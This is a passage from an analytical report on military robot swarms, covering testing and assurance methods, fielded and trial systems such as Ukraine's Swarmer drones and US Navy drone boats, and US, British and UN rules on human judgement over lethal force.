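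Adding a safeguard to each member can also change how the group behaves. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), researchers trained robots in simulation, then gave the real robots a guard that made them turn on the spot when a collision seemed near. Robots meant to gather stopped further apart than in simulation, and those meant to drive at full speed slowed down. But robots meant to hold a set speed did better than in simulation, apparently because of the guard. Testers therefore need to run the group with its safeguards switched on.

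### The AERoS process

AERoS, short for Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms, is a process for deciding what to test and what evidence to keep. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages, and the team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

| Stage | What the team does | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards the group could cause | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
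| 2. Requirements | Turns the hazards into measurable limits, with and without faults | The limits, and results of expert review and simulation |
| 3. Data | Chooses the test conditions and what to measure | Test environments, measures and a log of assumptions |
| 4. Behaviour | Designs the members' rules and tests the resulting group | Reasons for design choices, and test results |
| 5. Verification | Checks each limit by a method that suits it | A log of results for each limit |
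| 6. Deployment | Puts the behaviour on real machines and tries them in realistic settings | Expected differences from earlier tests, and trial results |

At each stage the team also writes an argument for why the evidence supports its safety claims. Together the six arguments form a safety case, which a regulator or commander could inspect.

The second stage matters most, because the later stages test only the requirements it sets. For the cloakroom, its sample limits cover the human supervisors as well as the robots. A trained worker should monitor between five and 20 robots at a time, and fewer than five robots may request that person's help at once. Other limits apply when part of the swarm is faulty. For example, if communications fail completely in 10 per cent of the robots, high-impact collisions must rise by less than 0.1 per cent.

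That last limit would be almost impossible to check on real robots. If a healthy swarm had one such collision every two days, a rise of 0.1 per cent would mean one extra collision in 2,000 days. Only simulation could cover enough time, and no simulator discussed here comes close to that accuracy. AERoS also does not specify how much testing is enough, since one of its sample requirements is to repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times".

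Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not applied the whole process to any one swarm, and that it does not cover robots that learn. The fire-exit trials applied only part of it. One sample requirement would also rule out most battlefields, because it allows the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that transmit their location to the robots.

In *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, the Abu Dhabi research institute TII calls AERoS "a good first effort". TII also wants swarms to stop faults from spreading during use, with members checking one another's data and discounting any member that seems faulty or hacked. This would help with faults that testers didn't foresee, but the checking is itself a group behaviour, so it needs its own tests.

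### When a simulator picks the wrong swarm

Designers often use simulation to choose between control programs. This works as long as the program that performs better in simulation also performs better in reality. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) checked this for 1,021 programs that earlier studies had tried on real robots. Results from the simulator in which the programs had been designed correctly predicted the better of two programs in only 47 per cent of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Results from a different simulator were correct in 54 per cent.

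The second simulator predicted each program's real performance much more accurately. Its typical error was about 50 per cent of the real performance, compared with 100 per cent for the original. Ligot and Birattari compare the problem to overfitting in machine learning, where a program learns the quirks of its training data. A program can likewise depend on quirks of the simulator, and testing it in a second simulator with different quirks may expose this.

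The original simulator was least accurate for neural networks produced by artificial evolution. Its typical error for these was about five times the real performance, compared with about 28 per cent for programs written by people. Hasselmann and colleagues had also found, using 20 real robots on five tasks, that evolved networks did well in simulation but only marginally better than random wandering in reality. Friction is one likely reason, because simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, while real ones got stuck. Programs assembled from ready-made behaviours lost much less of their performance.

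A more recent study provides weaker evidence. In *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours*, Ellis, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot searched faster alone or following a guide. In the largest arena, the physical robot was faster with a guide (a median of 120 seconds against 157), but the simulated robot was slower with one (317 seconds against 259). The direct comparisons were not statistically significant. Differences became significant only when the researchers combined the same few runs in thousands of ways, which adds no new evidence. Only one or two robots moved in each run, so the result is also weak evidence of how large groups behave.

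### Checking behaviour that members have learned

Learned behaviour is harder to check because nobody wrote the rules. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) addressed this problem for simulated drones that had learned to message one another while searching a grid for three targets. They approximated each drone's neural network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. Model-checking software then tested the trees against 18 requirements.

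The researchers required a probability of at least 90 per cent that all the drones would stay connected, directly or through others, throughout a mission of up to 200 steps. The drones reached 94.3 per cent, so the group would still break apart in about one mission in 18. The risk of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. The drones met 16 of the 18 requirements but missed two about performance, such as finding all the targets in time.

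These results apply to the trees, and small disagreements between the trees and the networks could add up. In the worst case, a 2.1 per cent disagreement at each of 200 steps would total 420 per cent, so this calculation puts no useful limit on the collision risk. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original networks 10,000 times. The networks' collision, boundary and spacing results differed from those of the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is reassuring, but the published comparison leaves out connectivity.

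The method also scales poorly. It took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven, and the researchers do not expect it to work beyond seven or eight without changes. They estimate the collision risk by adding up the risks for every pair. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03 per cent each the total is 1.35 per cent, which is over the 1 per cent limit even though every pair is safe. The margin for seven drones is also less secure than the researchers suggest, because they put the worst-case error from modelling the other drones at 1.68 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself.

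The drones also started at random places on the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the results may not hold if the drones start close together or if an adversary chooses their starting positions, and recommend monitoring during use as well.

Other researchers give up some generality so that their methods work for larger groups. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) concludes that methods that certify one specific property scale best, while the most formal methods scale worst. A certificate might be a safety score that each robot calculates from its distance to its neighbours, with a rule that keeps the score from falling below zero. If every neighbourhood stays safe, the whole group does too. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, had robots learn such scores and reported better safety in larger,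 denser simulated swarms than earlier methods achieved. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, reuse certificates between groups whose parts are connected in the same way, so engineers do not have to start again for each group.

This approach works for collisions, which happen between neighbours, but not for a requirement such as "at least 90 of 100 members stay in contact", because the swarm can split in two while every member is still in contact with its neighbours.

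### Whether weapons can rely on emergent behaviour

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that coordination between machines may rule out human control in some circumstances, but they disagree with people who think it inevitably does. The practical question is whether engineers can reliably limit emergent behaviour in an armed swarm or should prevent it by design.

Designing out emergent behaviour would mean using a central controller, as Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend, so that testers can examine the plan itself. But if the members fall back on local rules when jamming cuts them off, emergent behaviour can still occur, and testers have to check those rules too, in the conditions where the swarm is hardest to supervise.

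Those who would set limits instead can cite *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026), which treats a very large swarm as a density spread over an area, like a cloud. It places limits on that density and derives rules for the individual members from them. A limit might be that almost none of the swarm may drift over a village, though this could still allow one armed drone there. The density matches the members exactly only as the swarm becomes extremely large, and the published tests are simulations.

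There is not yet enough evidence to let emergent behaviour decide what a swarm attacks. The most thorough check described here covered seven simulated drones on a grid. Even with the realistic testing that US weapons policy requires, an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested. Emergent spacing and search patterns are easier to accept, because a mistake there usually means losing time or a drone.

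Designers could keep a swarm's collective behaviour and fit each weapon with a lock that opens only when a person approves a specific target. Testers could check much of this on single drones, because a lock that ignores messages from other drones works the same way in any formation. They would still have to test what the group shows the operator, because if drones repeat one another's reports, one drone's mistake could appear as ten apparently independent sightings.

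## What fielded and tested swarms leave to people

Armed forces rarely publish how they test a swarm or what stops its weapons from firing. Their announcements and the related press coverage are more useful for answering five simpler questions: how many machines acted at once, whether they coordinated among themselves, where decisions were made, what people decided, and who besides the maker vouches for the account. In the table, "unclear" means that the public evidence cited below is not enough to answer the question.

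| Case | Machines at once | Coordinated among themselves? | Where decisions happen | What people decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Officials called them a swarm | Unclear | Unclear | Officials' statements to local media |
| Ukrainian bombing drones with Swarmer software | Usually 3, up to 8 | Yes | Crew sets the task; drones choose which one bombs and when | Target zone and order to engage | An officer's account as well as the maker's |
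| Ukrainian cargo drones | Unclear | Not shown | Software plans all the routes | Area to fly to; manual control at the end | Defence Ministry statement |
| Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Unclear | Intended | Unclear | Tasks for a mixed fleet | Pentagon statement; results not yet public |
| US Army drones in Germany, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press coverage of a live-fire demonstration |
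| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | At least 2 | Intended | On board and in separate autonomy software | Unclear | Video and unnamed insiders |
| Swedish surveillance drones | 10 | Claimed | Unclear | Tasks for one or more swarms | Demonstration video and maker's statement |
| Thales's SwarmMaster | Unclear | Intended | Unclear | One operator in control | Trade-press report of flight trials |
| China's Jiutian carrier drone | None shown; 100 planned | Not shown | Unclear | Unclear | First flight of the carrier |

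Only the Ukrainian bombing drones have a combat record together with a description of who decides what.

### Gaza in 2021

Israel made an earlier claim of combat use in 2021, when military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. A 2025 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima as *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, reported that the Israeli military did not appear to have talked about swarming since. The military declined to comment.

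Some drone experts suspect that problems with the technology explain the silence, but secrecy would explain it just as well, because armed forces also keep quiet about weapons that work. The officials' claim is reasonable evidence that Israel used several drones together, but poor evidence of how people supervised them, because the drones might have divided the work themselves or followed separate instructions from people on the ground.

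### Small armed groups in Ukraine

The Journal article focused on Swarmer, a company whose software lets drones divide a task among themselves. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines, about a year before the article, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Analysts told the newspaper that they knew of no earlier routine use of swarm technology in combat.

A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times described a common mission against a Russian trench. The mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one will release its bombs and when. According to Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko,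 the drones can also adapt if one runs low on battery.

The officer usually flew three drones and knew of others who had flown eight. Swarmer had tested 25 and was preparing a test of more than 100. Nearly a year later, *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, still put combat use at this small scale and described coordinating even 25 systems as far from operating hundreds.

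Each mission needs a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine people without the software. For three drones, the crew falls from three people per drone to one. That helps an army short of soldiers a lot, but it is still far from one person supervising a hundred machines. If the same crew can handle eight drones, there are nearly three drones per person, though the officer did not say whether larger groups need more people.

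The officer's description doesn't make clear when the operator gives the order to attack. The operator may give it in advance, so that the drones attack whatever in the zone matches their target description. Or the operator may wait until the reconnaissance drone has found a trench, look at it, and then give the order. Only the second arrangement puts a person in the loop for the attack on that trench.

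Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, and *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* also says a human operator makes the decisions about lethal force. Both statements support the second reading. But Swarmer also promotes its software for use where the radio link is poor. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry, describes a model in which the operator sets the objective and the system carries out the mission even with limited communication. If the link fails before the drones find a target, they can either hold their bombs or act on an earlier command, and it is unclear from Swarmer's general assurance which they do.

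Even if the operator approves a strike at the right moment, time passes before the bombs fall. A bomber three kilometres away, flying at 15 metres per second, takes 200 seconds to reach the trench. In that time, soldiers might surrender or medics might arrive. Because the drones choose the moment of release, the operator needs to keep watching after giving the order and be able to cancel it.

The software has also failed in use: at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The officer did not give the cause, but the problem could easily get worse in larger groups. If every drone sends a separate message to each of the others, 25 drones exchange 600 messages in a round, a hundred times as many as three drones do. Success with three drones is therefore weak evidence that the same design will work with a hundred. The software also makes each drone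 more expensive, which matters to an army that loses so many.

### What a hundred thousand missions count

Swarmer's own figures suggest much wider use. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Swarmer (2026) put the total since April 2024 at more than 100,000 combat missions.

The 70,000 missions that Swarmer says its software "supported" are not necessarily swarm attacks, and could include flights by a single drone. The officer's unit had used the technology a little over a hundred times, so it would take about 700 units with the same record to reach 70,000. Some units may fly far more often, but it is also possible that most of the missions involved only one drone. Swarmer is listed on Nasdaq, so it has a reason to choose the broadest measure. A count of missions with at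 least three coordinating drones would be more useful, especially alongside a record of how often operators refused or cancelled a strike.

### One operator, several drones

Other Ukrainian units let one person run several drones, but there is no clear evidence that the drones coordinate with each other. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes a system for carrying supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

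This is close to central control, since the software coordinates the routes and the ministry describes no exchange between the drones. The drones do the routine flying and the operator finishes the delivery by hand, unlike in Swarmer's bombing missions, where the drones finish the attack after the operator gives an order.

Manual control at the end of each delivery limits how quickly the group can work. If each delivery takes two minutes of hand flying, ten drones need 20 minutes of the operator's time, and some have to wait if they arrive less than two minutes apart. Launching them one at a time helps to avoid a queue.

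The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but gives no starting number and does not rule out other causes, such as more drones or better weather. Its claim that the drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare is too strong. Flying without GPS protects them from GPS jamming, but the ministry says they navigate using secure communications, which an enemy can also try to jam.

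Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, applies a similar idea to bombing. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that, to save manpower, the unit relies on a single pilot for a whole raid. This makes the pilot more productive, but losing the pilot or the link could affect all five aircraft at once.

Using even more machines does not show that they operate as a swarm. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported a ground assault that Russian drones defeated. An assault with no soldiers on the ground can still have a remote driver for every robot. Axe expects the loss to matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later assault of the same size could succeed.

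Some drones may already be able to attack without human approval, whether or not they coordinate as a swarm. Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("No operator and no link"), relays a New Scientist report in which the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a battlefield trial about two years earlier. He said the drones found and struck targets by themselves after launch and may have killed people. The claim rests on his word alone.

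### Programmes and demonstrations

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, launched on 13 January 2026, is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of air, land and sea vehicles. The latest official account, published on 19 November and carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes a competition for software that works with any maker's vehicles. The Pentagon evaluated how well operators could assign tasks to the vehicles, manage them and understand them.

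Including understanding is a good sign for supervision, since an interface can make orders easy to give while hiding what the machines do with them. The Pentagon will publish results only when the competition ends, so no public measurement yet supports its statement that the software reduces the operator's workload. The announcement also doesn't specify the fleet size or whether the vehicles will coordinate directly or only through the orchestrating software.

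A week earlier, on 12 November, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Grafenwoehr, Germany. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on a target. A launcher on an unmanned ground vehicle then sent up several more, which struck a target autonomously. In a separate attack, soldiers flew a drone using video from its camera.

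Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, uses the word "swarms" for this event. The ground vehicle was certainly a mother ship in that it carried the drones, but Defence Industry Europe's account does not give the number of drones or any sign that they reacted to one another. "Autonomously" could also describe very different amounts of human control. A person might have chosen the target and left only the flight to the drones, much as the operator did in the V-BAT test, or the drones might have picked out the target themselves.

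*Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports that the Swedish government presented its swarm for intelligence and surveillance, which leaves no ambiguity about the use of force. A video shows ten quadcopters taking off and sending pictures to people on the ground. The Swedish company Saab, which helped design the control software, says one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone.

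The drones carry different sensors, payloads and communications equipment, so some losses would matter more than others. If only two of the ten had thermal cameras, losing both would end a night search even though eight drones were still flying. Gosselin-Malo also points out that drones of this size typically fly for only about 30 minutes. If recharging took an hour, Sweden would need 30 drones to keep ten in the air. A video of one flight does not show whether a single operator could manage those changeovers while studying the drones' images.

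The French company Thales is at an earlier stage with SwarmMaster, a system meant to let drones work together under a single operator. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported in 2026 that flight trials had begun. This is evidence that the system exists, but not that the drones coordinate reliably.

China's best-documented case is the Jiutian, which Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes as meant to release 100 smaller drones at high altitude. Its first flight did not demonstrate a swarm, and even a successful release would not show that the drones coordinate or that an operator can stop them.

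In 2025, Russian developers presented the Argus, a smaller, ground-based mother ship that carries several attack drones and can wait in ambush until an operator activates them remotely. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, found that despite claims of swarm AI and full autonomy, Russian systems remained mainly operator-driven, like Ukrainian ones. It also saw a gradual shift towards making decisions on board.

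### When US Navy drone boats failed

The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. In a July 2025 test off California, one unmanned boat stalled, and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained and verified video of the collision, and Dawn carried its report as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

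The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a drifting grey boat at high speed from the grey boat's starboard side. The black boat rode up over the other and, according to Reuters, crashed back into the water on the far side.

Weeks earlier, a crewed support boat had been towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

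A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The source did not describe the human error, and this account does not establish that an operator lost the radio link. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation rests on one unnamed person.

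After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The pause suggests that officials had concerns about the software, but it doesn't prove that this software caused either accident.

The reported problem was in how this kind of autonomy software worked with the boats' own systems. That differs from an error in the program itself, which could be a common-cause failure if several boats shared it. Each new type of boat needs its own connection to the shared program, so a program that works well with one may fail with another. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator has the same problem on a larger scale because it is supposed to work with many kinds of vehicles. If it connects to ten types, testers must check ten connections and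 then the mixed group.

The collision also shows why stopping is not always safe in a group. The Navy's 2014 boats would have stopped if they lost contact, which protects other traffic only if the boats behind can avoid them. Testers would need to stop one boat without warning while others approach at full speed, and check that both the software and the supervisor detect the stop in time.

Three months before the collision, the Navy office that bought the boats publicised a successful demonstration of the software used to control BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy". Even a successful demonstration can leave out situations such as a stalled boat or a boat on a tow line.

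### Whether anyone has a true swarm

Sceptics doubt that any of this amounts to swarm warfare. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (July 2026), Robert Tollast of the British think tank RUSI argued that current technology is better described as one operator controlling several machines. He wrote that live-fire trials had demonstrated swarms to an extent, but that nobody had used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

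The British arms company BAE Systems calls swarms "a long way from being deployed in reality" in *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026), a statement on the website of its drone subsidiary, Malloy Aeronautics. This is unusually candid for a company in the business, but it also serves a sales pitch. BAE blames problems of control for keeping swarms out of real operations, and it is developing a controller that takes spoken or written orders and lets each machine make local decisions. It says it has already demonstrated coordination between air and ground systems, but gives no numbers.

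The largest drone attacks support the sceptics. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones hidden deep inside Russia to strike strategic bombers. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like" because the drones used machine vision and autopilots. According to Militarnyi, the drones did not act as a group, and the attack succeeded because of 18 months of planning, deception and transport. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are also mostly salvos, because the drones generally follow assigned routes. There is no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves after losses. Some Russian decoys may relay signals, which would help the drones coordinate but would not be enough on its own.

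The small Ukrainian bombing groups count against BAE's statement. Their drones decide together which one will attack, so they meet a definition based on coordination, and Ukrainian forces were using them well before BAE published the statement. The groups are consistent with Tollast's claim about scale. Tollast told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that these operations fell short of what many would call a full swarm, meaning hundreds of drones, though even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive. Much of the disagreement is therefore about size. The newest reports, from November 2026, don't change this, because neither the cargo flights nor the 28 ground robots clearly involve machines coordinating among themselves.

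Tollast is also less sceptical about supervision than about swarming. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, but Tollast puts today's figure at 100. Tollast argues that waiting for fully autonomous swarms would mean missing gains that are available sooner, such as software that lets one team plan a strike by dozens of long-range drones or makes drones turn back when they encounter jamming.

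So far, coordination has been greatest in the attacks with the fewest drones and least in those with the most, so combat experience is a poor guide to supervising a large armed swarm. A crew of three can look at each trench that one reconnaissance drone finds, but could hardly check every target if a hundred drones nominated one every six seconds, as in the earlier example. Ukraine adopted the software partly because it has too few people, so assigning more of them to check targets would lose much of the benefit.

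## How much human authority over force law and policy require

The law of war requires people to make certain judgements before and during an attack, but it sets no minimum crew or maximum number of machines per person. A crew that studies one trench at a time can judge each attack separately. For a swarm, the legal question is whether anyone is able to make the required judgements.

These judgements come mainly from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. A truck full of shells is a lawful target, but an ambulance or a surrendering soldier is not. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and tactics that spare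 civilians, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, according to its official summary, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates them to follow the law of war. These duties belong to people even when a machine does part of the work. Software may help with distinction, for example by recognising a tank. Proportionality is harder to delegate, because the value of destroying a particular truck depends on the rest of the battle, and a robot in the swarm may have no information about that.

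### One attack or many

Suppose a swarm is to destroy ten trucks in half an hour, and planners expect an average of 0.2 civilian deaths per strike. The commander weighs one truck against 0.2 deaths ten times if each strike is a separate attack, or ten trucks against two deaths if the strikes together are one attack. The totals are the same, but the trucks may not all matter equally. If five wrecks would block the road, the last five strikes add one expected death and almost no advantage. In other cases the strikes make sense only as a group. For example, destroying one of four bridge-laying vehicles achieves little if any of the other three can get the enemy across the river.

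Several states, including Britain, declared on ratifying the protocol that they would measure military advantage over an attack as a whole. A commander can therefore treat a swarm's coordinated strikes as one attack when assessing their military advantage. But a single judgement may not be enough for every strike, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues throughout.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of a judgement that may no longer apply when the swarm arrives. A brigade launches a swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm reaches them. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, even within the original search area.

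A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so after that time it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm searching that circle might find tanks from another unit, or a crew trying to surrender. The commander approved an attack on one formation in one place, without knowing about these other tanks. One approval can reasonably cover many strikes only as long as the facts it was based on still apply to the last drone's target.

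### Civilians arrive after ten minutes

Suppose an operator authorises a swarm to strike military vehicles in an area two kilometres square for 30 minutes. There are no civilians there at the start, and the swarm strikes one vehicle every two minutes on average. After ten minutes, buses full of civilians drive in. The operator's decision may have been lawful when it was made, but the operator assumed there were no civilians in the area, and that is no longer true.

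The table compares three ways to arrange the operator's authority by the number of strikes that would go ahead after the buses arrive without anyone having considered them.

| What the operator controls | Strikes if the link works | Strikes if the link fails when the buses arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Approves the task and can stop it | About 1.1 | About 10 |
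| Sets limits beforehand only | About 10 | About 10 |

In the first row, a drone takes 40 seconds to reach its target after approval, so there is about one chance in three that a strike is already under way. In the second, the operator takes 90 seconds to notice the buses and 30 seconds to decide. Another 15 seconds pass before the order reaches the drones and any final dive ends. In the third, the swarm continues for the remaining 20 minutes.

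Some of these strikes would still be lawful. A tank more than a kilometre from the buses might be a proportionate target, but somebody has to judge whether it is. Approving each target helps only if the operator can see enough to judge. A picture cropped closely around a truck would not show the bus behind it, and an operator with 12 seconds per decision, as in the earlier example, might not ask for a wider one.

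Planners can also make limits work better than the bottom row suggests. They could program the drones to hold fire near buses or people on foot, though this leaves the judgement to image-recognition software. Or they could make the permission expire every five minutes unless the operator renews it. If the buses arrived just after a renewal, the drones would make about 2.5 strikes before the permission came up for renewal again, instead of ten. A broken link would then end the attack, because no renewal could get through. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link, but the mission would fail rather than continue with nobody able to stop it.

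### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples include a particular flight of aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to count as a specific target group.

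On that reading, the swarm in the 30-minute case is an autonomous weapon if it chooses the vehicles itself, and a semi-autonomous one if the operator approves each vehicle. The drones could be identical in both cases. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security uses this example to show that a weapon's classification depends on how armed forces choose to use it as well as what it can do.

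The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". In 2016 the United States told the UN that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the directive. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship under missile attack needs different rules from a patrol in a town. But under this wording, two commanders could both claim to comply even if one considered a single approval enough for the whole 30 minutes and the other insisted on approving every vehicle.

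The directive is more specific about limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further instructions. This rule would apply to a drone that strayed outside the two-kilometre square. It might not cover the case of the buses, because the swarm would still be within its area and time limit. It would have broken another constraint only if someone had thought to include civilians.

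A weapon's makers must show that it performs reliably under realistic conditions before the Pentagon fields it. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular kind of weapon. Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. The Pentagon has not confirmed this directly.

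The directive's definitions cover groups of targets but not groups of weapons. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 version's list of reasons why a weapon might hit something unintended, including human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and cyberattacks. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention machines that each work properly but together produce a bad result. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would help with swarms, because reviewers would have to examine the shared software and the group's decisions as well as each drone.

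### Revisions to the American rules

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and review it every year after that. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor what a system does and its results, and can correct it when necessary. This standard is hard to meet for a swarm with limits set only beforehand, because nobody can monitor or correct it once the link is gone, though officials could argue that no correction was needed. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, so the power to stop a swarm would have to belong to the armed forces, not its manufacturer.

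A Senate committee went further the same month. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Shared records of near misses would be particularly useful for swarms, because a single operator might never see a rare mistake.

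Manual control is less practical for a swarm than for a single aircraft, because nobody can fly a hundred drones by hand. A fail-safe could realistically do no more than stop the attack, send the drones home or give an operator manual control of a few of them.

It was still uncertain whether the bill would pass Congress, and the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would rely on a Pentagon testing office to check realistic performance, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a congressional watchdog found in October that the Pentagon's AI weapons projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines.

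### British policy and the UN talks

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be supervision in real time or operating limits that people set beforehand. All three arrangements in the 30-minute case could therefore be acceptable in some setting, and the argument would be about whether they were acceptable in this one. The ministry's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, adds testing requirements. As in American policy, the standard for human involvement applies to a weapon system, which leaves open whether a swarm is one system or many.

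The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons without settling whether it would be binding. Their chair told a later UN meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

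The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that ended on 21 November. An overwhelming majority of states had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for one within a year. Russia objected, and the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

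The UN process has therefore produced no binding rule on human judgement, testing or groups of weapons, though the existing law of war still applies. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability to the draft. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that do not allow meaningful human control.

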